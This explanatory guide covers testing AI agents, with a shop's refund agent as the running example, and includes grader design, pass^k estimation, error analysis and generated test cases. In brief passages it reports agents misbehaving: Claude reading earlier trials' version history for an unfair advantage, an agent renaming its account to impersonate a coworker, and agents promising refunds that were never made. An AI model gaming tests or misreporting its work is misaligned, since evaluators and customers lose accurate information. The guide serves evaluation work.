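# Generating test cases for AI agents and developing agents against them

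## What a test case for an agent contains

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and chooses each step based on the last one's result. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and gather information. Before they let an agent act on real accounts, they want to know how often it gets the work right, so they give it tasks in a controlled copy of its environment and check what it did. A test case is one such task together with the conditions for passing it. Many teams also develop the agent against its test cases. They change an instruction, a tool or the underlying model, run the cases again, and keep the change if the results improve.

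Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* defines an agent as a program in which a language model decides the next step as it goes, unlike a workflow, where a programmer fixed the steps in advance. According to the guide, customer support suits agents because it combines conversation with actions that software can carry out.

The running example is a refund agent for an online shop. It can look up customers and orders, issue refunds, and escalate a conversation, which means handing it to a human colleague. Once it has verified the customer's identity, it may refund up to 100 dollars within 30 days of delivery. It must escalate every other request.

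### Why an expected answer is not enough

A test of a plain language model can consist of a question and the correct answer. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. Agents are harder to test partly because they can behave differently each time they run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents built on 15 models five times on every task of two benchmarks. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still differed between runs of the same task, for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

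Errors also carry forward. For example, a refund agent that opens the wrong order at its second step can do everything afterwards correctly and still refund the wrong item and close with a well-written message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the first fault. At the median, the fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared after another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model did the tracing, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

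An agent changes its environment as it works. Wang and colleagues retell a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have changed the account name back. A restart would not undo a refund either, so a test has to inspect the shop's records as well as the agent's words.

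Finally, there may be several correct ways to complete a task. The refund agent can open the order before or after the customer's profile, and the test should accept both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned for, but it failed the test as written. An airline might not have considered that result a success, which is a good reason to write down the conditions for success.

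### One test case, written out

The following case gives the refund agent a request that it should grant.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Date in the environment | 20 March 2026 |
| Customer record | Customer 318, Dana Whitlock, dana@example.com, postcode 60614 |
| Order record | Order 5512, customer 318: one kettle, 64 dollars, delivered 8 March 2026, paid with card ending 4410 |
| Refunds and escalations | None |
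| Tools | verify_identity, get_order, issue_refund, escalate |
| Customer's message | "The kettle in order 5512 came with a cracked lid and I'd like my money back. I'm at dana@example.com, postcode 60614." |
| Required end state | Exactly one refund: order 5512, 64 dollars, card ending 4410. No escalation. All other records unchanged |
| Required in the reply | The amount refunded |
| Forbidden actions | Calling issue_refund before verify_identity has succeeded; calling issue_refund more than once; opening another customer's order |

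The test must set the current date because "within 30 days" can't be applied without it. If the date moves to 20 April, the correct result for the same message becomes no refund and one escalation. A shop needs both versions, because testing only refunds that are due may lead to an agent that refunds nearly everything.

The required end state follows the design of a widely used benchmark. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote retail and airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. (Later versions, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), corrected many of these tasks and added banking and voice.) They worded each customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one final database. The score is a product,

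$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where the first factor is 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the second is 1 if the replies contain the required information. Either failure makes the score zero. The conversation can wander as it likes, since only the result counts.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap. An agent could break the policy by processing a return before the customer confirms it, and still leave the database correct. In the kettle case, a refund issued before the identity check would put the right row in the refunds table. The list of forbidden actions is there to catch such violations. Each case in *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a framework for testing agents written in Java, also lists allowed and forbidden tools and rules for their parameters. Such a list does not contradict Anthropic's advice about fixed sequences, because verifying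 identity before issuing a refund is the shop's own rule, whereas opening the order before the profile is just one way of working.

A trial is one attempt by the agent at the test case. Every trial needs a fresh copy of the environment, meaning the databases, files, applications and tools that the agent can read and change. Otherwise, the second trial would start with the kettle already refunded. Data left over from earlier trials can also give an agent an unfair advantage. Anthropic, for example, found Claude reading the version history from earlier trials.

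The trace, also called the transcript or trajectory, is the full record of a session's messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, regardless of what the agent says about it. If an agent tells a customer "Your refund is on its way", that message is part of the trace, and the outcome is whether the refunds table contains the refund. In an example from Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals*, an agent orders a hot latte for a user who asked for an iced one. The order goes through and the logs look normal, but the drink is wrong. Experimenters therefore tend to ignore the agent's own claim to have finished. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), for example, scored completion with a check hidden from the agent.

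A suite is a set of test cases that a team runs and reports together. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the suite. It prepares environments, starts trials, records traces and adds up results. The agent harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by assembling what the model reads and carrying out its tool calls. A test always measures the model and the agent harness together, so a failure can come from the harness. In 26 of 58 failed runs that Wang and colleagues scanned, a content filter had stopped the coordinating model, and the agent harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

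People still use these words in different ways. NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on automated testing in January 2026. In the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked readers which terms the field should standardise.

### Graders

A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded, and one test case can have several. Code works well for checking anything with a definite right answer. In the kettle case, a few lines of code can compare the refunds table with the required end state and search the trace for a refund issued too early. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects correct answers in a form its author did not expect. Anthropic describes a benchmark whose grader required 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong.

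A model judge is a language model used as a grader. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as taking the thing to be judged and a supplied context, such as a list of criteria, and returning a verdict. It can assess whether the reply explained the refund clearly, which string comparison cannot. But it costs more to run than code, may change its verdict from one run to the next, and needs calibration against human graders. Some designs allow an "inconclusive" verdict. The judge in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) may return one, for instance, when the conversation ran out of turns before reaching the point under test.

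People handle nuance best, and their verdicts are the standard for calibrating model judges, but they are slow, expensive and fallible. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether one production agent had completed its tasks. Human reviewers alone were right 67.9% of the time, a model judge alone 75.6%, and the two together 82.1%. These figures have no confidence intervals, so they are only weak evidence for combining the two, but they are a reason not to treat one reviewer's verdict as the truth.

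Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, model judges where necessary and people sparingly. But in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of the surveyed teams with deployed agents relied on human review, 52% on model judges and 42% on rules in code. Interviews suggested that this is because much of the work in support, personnel and compliance calls for expertise that simple checks cannot capture. The refund agent is easier to check with code because a database records who received how much, and when. Refunds are also risky. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation for every model.

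### Before and after release

A capability test measures improvement on something the agent mostly fails at today. For the refund agent, it might be a message that asks for a change of address and two refunds, one of them over the limit. A regression test is one the agent already passes, and it shows when a change breaks something. The kettle case should soon be a regression test. A score of 30% on a capability suite leaves room to improve, but a score of 90% on a regression suite means that something needs repair. As the agent improves, capability tests that it passes reliably can move into the regression suite.

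Teams run both kinds before release, when a wrong refund costs nothing. After release, they monitor live sessions for errors, complaints and requests that nobody foresaw. Monitoring shows what customers actually ask for, but customers run into the problems first, and a live session has no required end state to compare it with. Many teams still rely on it. Of the 20 deployments that *Measuring Agents in Production* studied in depth, 15 had no set of tasks with expected outputs. Their teams used user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of an agent on live traffic.

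### pass@k and pass^k

Because an agent's runs vary, the result of a test case is a success rate over repeated trials. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, written pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all $k$ succeed, written pass^k, is $p^k$. At a success rate of 75% and three trials, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works. A shop whose agent issues refunds should use pass^k, because it can't make several attempts at a customer's refund and keep only the best.

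In practice nobody knows $p$. A team runs $n$ trials, counts $c$ successes, and estimates:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The first estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), and the second comes from Yao and colleagues. The estimate for a whole suite is the average over its test cases. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to pick $k$ trials out of $n$, so the second formula gives the share of those picks that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 trials, there are 56 ways to pick three trials, and 20 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%.

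Cubing the observed success rate of 75% (6 out of 8) gives 42%, but that is the right chance of three successes in three trials only if the true rate is known to be 75%. The rate observed in eight trials varies around the true one, and cubing exaggerates high readings more than it reduces low ones, so this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average. Chen and colleagues showed that the matching shortcut for pass@k is also biased, but downwards. More trials bring the unbiased estimate closer to the shortcut's 42%. With 75 successes in 100 trials, it is 41.8%.

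An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 5 successes in 8 trials, the estimate of pass^3 is 18%, and with 7 it is 63%, so a single trial can change it substantially. The trials must also be independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls using the number of test cases as $n$ a category error.

Averaging pass^k over a suite can show whether an agent's failures are concentrated on particular cases, which the plain success rate hides. Suppose one agent always passes three of four test cases and never passes the fourth, while another passes each case three times out of four. Both succeed 75% of the time, but pass^3 is 75% for the first and 42% for the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a team can work on failures that stay in one place, but has no such target when failures are unpredictable. Real agents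 fall in between. In 2024 Yao and colleagues measured a 61% success rate for GPT-4o on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so many of the failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. Newer models succeed more often, but Rabanser and colleagues still found a clear gap between pass@k and pass^k in models released up to mid-2026.

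The shop's team first finds out how the refund agent fails, then produces test cases for those failures and checks that each case is fair and its graders are right. It runs every case several times before deciding whether the new version may handle customers' money. Teams disagree on whether to create the first cases before building the agent.

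## Finding the failures worth testing

Most teams that run an agent already have a record of its failures. *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by the software company LangChain, found that 89% of respondents could inspect what their agents had done, but only 52% ran tests before release. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, which cites the survey, warns that a team that inspects runs without testing before release can study a failure and still ship it again. Teams usually use error analysis to decide which failures are worth testing. They read traces, which are records of the agent's runs, note what went wrong and sort the notes into types. The method comes from qualitative research, where social scientists use it to analyze interviews.

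### Error analysis step by step

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar describe the procedure in *AI Evals*. The team collects traces that cover different users and kinds of request. One person who knows the users well, perhaps the shop's head of support, reads each trace and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong. Researchers call this open coding. The reader stops at the first failure because later ones often result from it.

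The reader notes problems and leaves their causes for later, which lets them get through more traces. The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault. If the agent tells a customer that a parcel has shipped but has no tool for fetching the tracking link, the missing link still belongs in the notes.

The reader then groups similar notes into named types, a step called axial coding. The names should be specific enough to test. According to *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, "reasoning issue" is too vague, whereas a team can check for "missing identity verification". A language model can propose groups, but a person has to review them. In an example from Husain and Shankar, a model groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as "login issues", although the two need different fixes.

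Ready-made lists of failure types also exist. MAST, a taxonomy that researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2025, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, such as ignoring another agent's input or stopping before the task is complete. A reader can use it as a reminder of what to look for, but it contains nothing about refunds or delivery dates. A match also doesn't always mean that something went wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found that one type, repeating steps, was common in both successful and failed runs. For one model, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

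Finally, the reader counts the traces of each type. If the agent works in stages, it helps to tabulate the last step that succeeded against the first that failed. In one such table in *AI Evals*, the agent wrote a database query but failed to run it in 12 cases, and chose a tool but failed to plan a calendar entry in only 2. The reader stops when new traces neither reveal new types nor change the existing ones, a point researchers call theoretical saturation.

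### How many traces to read

Husain and Shankar recommend collecting about 100 varied traces and reading at least 30 by hand before a model makes any suggestions. A model can then search the rest for more instances of the failures described so far, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each one. Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough for a first test suite, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small suite can detect.

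These numbers are practitioners' rules and do not come from experiments. Husain and Shankar themselves call their advice "sharp opinions". But it is easy to work out what a random batch is likely to miss. If a failure occurs in a share $q$ of all sessions, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen traces contain no instance of it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a failure occurs in 5% of sessions, the chance of missing it entirely is 21% after reading 30 traces and under 1% after 100. If it occurs in 1% of sessions, the chance is still 37% after 100 traces. A reader who learns nothing new from the last few dozen traces has therefore probably seen the common failures, but may have missed a rare and serious one.

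### Choosing which traces to read

Teams look for rare failures by choosing traces that seem likely to contain them. *AI Evals* compares five ways of choosing these traces, and each misses some kinds of failure.

| Method | Which traces it selects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any trace, with equal probability | Rare failures, if the batch is small |
| Clustering | A few from each group of similar traces | Differences that the grouping ignores |
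| Extreme values | The longest, the slowest, those with the most tool calls | Failures in sessions of ordinary length and speed |
| Classifier | Those that a model or an existing test flags | Failures that nobody has described yet |
| User feedback | Those with complaints or low ratings | Problems that users do not report |

Clustering the refund agent's conversations by what customers wrote would group a refund issued before the identity check with a correct one, because the customers' messages would be similar. Complaints are an even worse way to find such failures, because a customer has no reason to complain about receiving a refund that the policy forbids. Anthropic also describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

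Some traces in every batch should be picked at random. They give the team a chance of finding failures that no complaint or classifier points to. They are also the only part of the batch that shows how common a failure is. If half the traces come from complaints, the share of bad sessions will be far higher in the batch than in live traffic.

If an agent has no customers yet, test cases can come from its developers. Anthropic suggests starting with the checks that developers already make by hand before each release. LangChain's developers use their own agents every day and treat each error as a possible test, according to the company's *How we build evals for Deep Agents*.

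### Criteria drift

Reviewers' standards change as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". In its study, a model picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Nine practitioners marked its outputs as good or bad, while a second program suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks for each one.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they marked outputs. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For instance, two participants had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most items. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant. The participants needed criteria to mark outputs, but marking was also how they discovered what their criteria were.

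Participants might not have settled on fixed criteria even with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. A new model or instruction could make the criteria drift again. The evidence is thin, since nine developers spent at most 40 minutes each on short outputs from a single model call. Still, an agent's trace gives a reviewer far more to reconsider than a list of names does.

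A rubric, a written list of criteria for judging an agent's work, is only a draft until somebody has used it to review traces. Husain and Shankar think that a detailed rubric can make reviews worse, because reviewers check its items and overlook everything else. In their example, a support agent escalates refunds exactly as the policy requires, and the reviewer notices how frustrating this is for customers only after reading several conversations. When a criterion changes, the reviewer has to re-mark earlier traces. One participant in the 2024 study twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

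Drift can also lower the standard. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns moved the criterion towards what the model was already doing. The refund agent's 100-dollar limit and identity check come from the shop's policy, and reading traces is no reason to relax them. Reading should inform the criteria that the policy leaves open, such as when the agent ought to ask a question before acting. (Whether to write any tests before the agent exists is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

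Products and users change too, so *AI Evals* recommends reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual traces a week between reviews.

### How well models find failures by themselves

All this reading takes time, and a model could in principle do it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do it. Four annotators labelled 841 errors in 148 traces, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. Most of the traces came from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark, and the rest from agents repairing software in SWE-bench. Models had to identify the step where each error occurred and the type of error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy (the score for getting both right) of 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Scores were lower on longer traces.

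Two studies tested newer models on the same traces. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read each trace in one pass and then judge it step by step, with further checks on the whole trace. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared a single pass by GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron, a system in which the same model must support each finding with evidence that a separate checker confirms.

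| Study | Model and method | GAIA | SWE-bench | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4, one pass | 15% | 1% | errors the model reported |
| Madvil and colleagues | GPT-5.4, step by step | 62% | 64% | errors the model reported |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, one pass | 22% | 4% | errors people had labelled |
| Sanayei and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron | 44% | 10% | errors people had labelled |

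The 62% and the 44% are not comparable because the studies used different measures, shown in the last column. If a trace contains six errors and a model correctly reports only one, it scores 100% by Madvil and colleagues' measure and 17% by Sanayei and colleagues'. Both studies did find that a single pass over a long trace works badly.

No model could score 100% on the benchmark, because its human labels are inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which an agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators attributed the error to the tool's step in two places and to the model's step in two others. Two of the benchmark's error types, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", also describe nearly the same thing.

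Error analysis requires finding the first error in a trace, and models are weak at this. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.4 working inside the coding agent Claude Code found the first error in 24% of the easier research traces and 7% of the harder ones. Customer service traces seem to be easier. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), seven models located the step that decided a failure in 51% to 66% of customer service traces from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. Their averages across all seven sets of tasks were 40% to 44%. The scoring counted answers up to three steps too early as correct. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models can also disagree about the causes of failures, even when they receive the same inputs and definitions.

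They do much better once people have written down what to look for. Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on 100 sessions of a personal assistant, with 2,586 criteria that people had marked as met or unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of those it flagged were unmet. It disagreed with the human verdict 65 times, and all but three of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what had happened. The sessions differ from TRAIL's, so the gap between the two results is only a rough measure of how much written criteria help. But it fits the division of labour that Husain and Shankar recommend, in which people discover the types of failure and models search for more instances.

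They keep models out of the first 30 traces because early suggestions can bias the reader. A model might also file every complaint about "lag" under general performance problems, so the team would never learn that slow replies were a recurring complaint. LangChain relies more on models and has agents analyse its traces at scale, because many are too large to read comfortably. Its developers also use those agents daily, which helps them notice what the analysis misses.

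### The refund agent's first 100 traces

Suppose the shop's team reads 100 traces of the refund agent, 60 chosen at random and 40 chosen for complaints, unusual length or repeated tool calls. If a trace contains several failures, the team counts only the first. The numbers are invented.

| First failure | Random (60) | Selected (40) | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply omits when the money will arrive | 5 | 4 | Fixes the instructions |
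| Agent escalates a refund it should have granted | 4 | 3 | Writes tests |
| Agent refunds an order delivered more than 30 days ago | 3 | 4 | Writes tests |
| Customer needs a return label, which the agent cannot create | 3 | 2 | Asks engineers for a new tool |
| Agent refunds the wrong one of several orders | 1 | 5 | Writes tests |
| Agent issues a refund before checking identity | 1 | 4 | Fixes the tool and writes tests |
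| Payment fails, but the agent promises the money | 0 | 3 | Writes tests |
| No failure | 43 | 15 | |

The random traces suggest that about 28% of sessions contain some failure (17 of 60). The selected traces have a higher rate, 63%, because of how the team chose them. They were still worth reading, since only they contain the false promise after a failed payment.

The most common failure, not saying when the money would arrive, doesn't need a test yet. Nobody had told the agent to include this, so the team adds a sentence to its instructions. Husain and Shankar advise fixing such gaps in the instructions first and saving the more expensive automated checks for failures that persist. The agent can't provide a return label because that feature is missing, so changing the instructions won't fix that failure.

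Refunds issued before the identity check are less common but much more serious. The team can change issue_refund so that it refuses to run until verify_identity has succeeded, and add a test. Ranking failures by count alone would have put this one near the bottom of the list. Deshpande and colleagues found the same problem in TRAIL, where formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 42% of all errors, while rarer failures of the underlying systems could be catastrophic.

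That leaves five types to test. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* recommends promoting one representative trace from each group of similar failures and keeping references to the others, because a suite full of near-duplicates is expensive to run and still misses new forms of the same bug. (A later section describes the work of turning a trace into a repeatable test.) LangChain warns against adding hundreds of tests, since every test a team keeps influences the agent's behaviour.

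That pressure can push the agent the wrong way if the tests are one-sided. A suite built only from complaints would consist mostly of refunds that were due, so it risks producing the agent mentioned earlier that pays nearly everyone. If the team tested only late refunds and unverified customers, an agent that escalated every request would pass everything. Anthropic faced this problem with web search in Claude. Its team tested Claude on questions that need a search, such as the weather, and on questions that don't, such as who founded Apple, and still needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

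The shop can write its cases in pairs, with the two cases in each pair differing in one decisive fact. The agent must refund a kettle that arrived 30 days ago, but refuse and escalate the request if it arrived 31 days ago. Other pairs can differ in price, at 100 or 101 dollars, or in whether the postcode matches the customer's record. Two pairs for each of the five types make 20 cases, the lower end of Anthropic's range. An agent that always pays or always escalates then fails about half of them.

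The halves need not be exactly equal. *AI Evals* discusses a similar problem, testing whether a model declines questions it cannot answer. It suggests starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but treats their variety and difficulty as more important. Customers' requests will not come in those proportions, so a 90% pass rate on the suite does not mean the agent handles 90% of live requests correctly.

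## Generating test inputs without users

A shop that has not launched its refund agent has no customer sessions to read. Even a busy shop may see some failures too rarely to study them. In both cases, the team can use a language model to write customer messages, then run the agent on them and read the traces as it would live ones.

### Dimensions and tuples

If the team just asks a model for test questions, it will get many versions of the same few. Language models produce likely text, and the most likely message to a refund agent is a polite request about a faulty product that includes the order number. Repeating the prompt mostly produces the same request about a different product.

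*AI Evals* recommends deciding how requests should vary before writing any messages. The team lists the dimensions along which requests differ and the values each dimension can take. A tuple is a combination of one value from each dimension. People write the first 20 tuples by hand to get to know the problem, and then a model can propose more. A model then turns each tuple into a message, using a separate prompt to avoid repetitive phrasing.

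The dimensions should reflect guesses about where the agent will fail. The refund agent could have these five:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Item condition | Unopened, opened, damaged |
| Customer's manner | Polite, angry, vague |
| Order age | Delivered 30 or 31 days ago |
| Amount | 100 or 101 dollars |
| Identity check | Postcode matches the record or does not |

For an agent, only part of the tuple belongs in the customer's message. Suppose the tuple is a damaged item, an angry customer, 30 days, 101 dollars and a matching postcode. The team adds a 101-dollar blender, delivered 30 days ago, to the order records. The model then writes something like "The jug was in pieces when I opened the box. I want my money back today." A model that writes messages without seeing the records may refer to orders that don't exist. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes invented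 identifiers as a common fault of earlier generators.

To get more tuples, a program can list every combination and a model can remove the impossible ones, which keeps the rare combinations. Alternatively, a model can propose tuples directly. These are more realistic but tend to be generic and miss rare cases, so *AI Evals* suggests direct generation mainly when many combinations are impossible. The refund agent has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, all of which can occur.

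### Covering every pair of values

At eight trials each, 72 cases require 576 conversations every time the team changes the agent. Pairwise coverage needs far fewer. It requires only that every value of one dimension appears at least once with every value of each other dimension. Condition and manner alone have nine combinations, so no set smaller than nine can work, and nine cases are enough:

| Case | Item | Manner | Days | Dollars | Postcode | Correct result |
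|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unopened | Polite | 31 | 101 | Wrong | Escalate |
| 2 | Unopened | Angry | 30 | 100 | Wrong | Escalate |
| 3 | Unopened | Vague | 30 | 100 | Right | Refund |
| 4 | Opened | Polite | 30 | 100 | Right | Refund |
| 5 | Opened | Angry | 31 | 100 | Right | Escalate |
| 6 | Opened | Vague | 30 | 101 | Wrong | Escalate |
| 7 | Damaged | Polite | 30 | 100 | Wrong | Escalate |
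| 8 | Damaged | Angry | 30 | 101 | Right | Escalate |
| 9 | Damaged | Vague | 31 | 100 | Right | Escalate |

These nine cases reveal any fault that depends on one value or on two together, unless something else in the case hides it. An agent that never checks the postcode would still get case 1 right if it noticed that the order was too old. Cases 2 and 7 reveal this fault because the postcode is the only reason to escalate them.

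The nine cases can miss faults that appear only when three or more particular values occur together. They contain 83 of the 134 possible combinations of three values. None of them involves a damaged item for which a refund is due, because that requires four values at once: damaged, 30 days, 100 dollars and the right postcode. An agent that wrongly escalated every request about a damaged item could therefore pass all nine, although it would fail the kettle case.

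The set is also one-sided, because an agent that escalates everything passes seven of the nine cases. It would pass an even larger share of the full 72, of which only nine call for a refund. The shop can fix both problems by adding the seven missing combinations of condition and manner for which a refund is due, for a total of 16 cases with nine refunds and seven escalations.

### Generating cases from a written policy

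Many companies already have a document that lists what their agent must and must not do, and a model can extract the rules from it. Abichandani and colleagues keep the five most important rules and list every subset of them, which gives at most 32. Each subset determines which rules the customer's request challenges. The empty subset gives an ordinary request, and larger subsets give harder cases. One model removes contradictory subsets, and another searches the database for records that fit each remaining subset. If the correct response is a refusal, the records must contain the reason for refusing.

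Listing subsets becomes impractical for longer policies. Thirty rules have over a billion subsets, and most of those would never come up in one conversation. Levi and Kadar (2025), in *IntellAgent*, link the rules in a graph instead. A model rates the difficulty of each rule and scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to arise together. To build a case, the program picks a target difficulty and a starting rule, then moves from rule to rule. It goes from rule $g$ to rule $h$ with probability

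$$P(h \mid g) = \frac{E_{gh}}{\sum_k E_{gk}},$$

where $E_{gh}$ is the score of that pair. It stops once the difficulties of the collected rules add up to the target. When Levi and Kadar chose the next rule uniformly at random, they got unrelated rules. When they always chose the highest score, they got three rules about changing a reservation. Weighted choice falls between these extremes.

One of their retail cases combines two rules: verify customers before changing their address, and refuse requests about anyone else's account. The model first writes the story with placeholders. Customer U1 wants to change her address from A1 to A2, and partway through she asks about an order that belongs to her spouse, U2. The program then creates database records and replaces the placeholders, so U1 becomes Emma Jones and U2 becomes Liam Smith. But the published version still gives the new address as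 "A2", which apparently leaves the customer with no address to give. Mistakes like this are a reason to read generated cases before using them.

Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 cases for each of τ-bench's two domains and tested six models from 2024 on them. The models' success rates correlated with their τ-bench scores at 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail. Six models is a small sample, though, and the rates themselves didn't always match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on 70% of the generated airline cases but only 46% of τ-bench's. The generated cases were therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often each would succeed.

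The quality of generated test cases also depends on the model that writes them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) ran the same pipeline with five models, and the stronger ones generally wrote more consistent cases. The description of what the agent should do was a weak point. It sometimes included invented steps or forbidden actions, handled compensation incorrectly, or left out a confirmation or question that the policy requires. In one case, a customer only wants to cancel a flight, but the description says the agent should start by asking how she will pay for a change, so an agent that follows the policy would fail the test.

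Generated cases can still be more demanding than hand-written ones. Koren and colleagues counted 1.5 to 2.3 conflicts with the policy per case from the best generators, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 in the airline tasks of τ³-bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench.

Later systems build the graph from other material. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) links the sections of procedural manuals, the longest over 16,000 words, and favours sections that earlier cases have neglected. It generated 703 cases and kept 285 after automatic checks for contradictions and a final human review. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), the graph represents a procedure, and each path through it becomes a customer's journey. Five contact-centre workers reviewed every graph, which takes less work than reviewing every case made from it. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*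 builds the graph from traces, which helps if nobody has written the policy down. *Inverting the Shield* (2026), which generates safety tests from policies, provides some evidence that the graph itself matters, reporting that following it finds violations that random sampling misses.

### Whether generated suites catch defects

A test suite can cover an agent's policy well and still miss defects in the agent. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven defects in an airline agent, one at a time. A model had extracted 30 requirements from the policy and written three scenarios for each: an ordinary request, an edge case, and a difficult request with no bad intent. A defect counted as caught if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. The 90 generated scenarios caught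 one of the seven defects, and the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks caught none.

If $b$ of a suite's $N$ scenarios involve the broken part and passed before the defect, the defect can lower the pass rate by at most $b/N$. One defect removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Only 12 of the 90 scenarios involved this tool, and 8 of those had passed, so the pass rate could fall by at most 8/90, or about 9 percentage points. All 8 failed, but the suite still missed the defect. On the hand-written tasks, the same defect broke every passing task that needed the tool, but total passes rose from 25 to 27 because other tasks happened to go better on the second run.

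Yadav therefore recommends reporting results for each requirement separately. Among the 12 scenarios that involved the cancellation tool, the pass rate fell by 67 percentage points. A table of requirements also shows gaps in the tests before anything breaks. Another defect deleted the rule on cancelling within 24 hours, and none of the 90 scenarios tested that rule.

The generated suite caught one of the seven defects, which made the agent transfer customers to a human whether or not it should. Five of 20 smaller suites, each with 30 randomly drawn mixed scenarios, also caught it, but a suite of 30 ordinary requests caught none of the seven. This favours including difficult requests, but the experiment was small, each scenario ran only once per version of the agent, and the same model played the agent, the customer and the judge.

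### Metamorphic tests

The methods so far require somebody to state the correct result of every case, and Koren and colleagues' examples show how easily a model gets this wrong. Metamorphic testing doesn't need the correct result. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the outcome alone or alter it predictably, then compares the two outcomes. If the outputs $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ are not related as they must be, something is wrong, even if nobody knows what either output should be. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the method to agents from ordinary software testing, where people have used it on compilers, databases and search engines.

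The refund agent should satisfy these three relations:

1. Rewrite the customer's message in an angry tone, keeping the facts. The decision and the amount should stay the same.
2. Halve the price in the order record. If the agent refunded the original order, it should now refund half as much.
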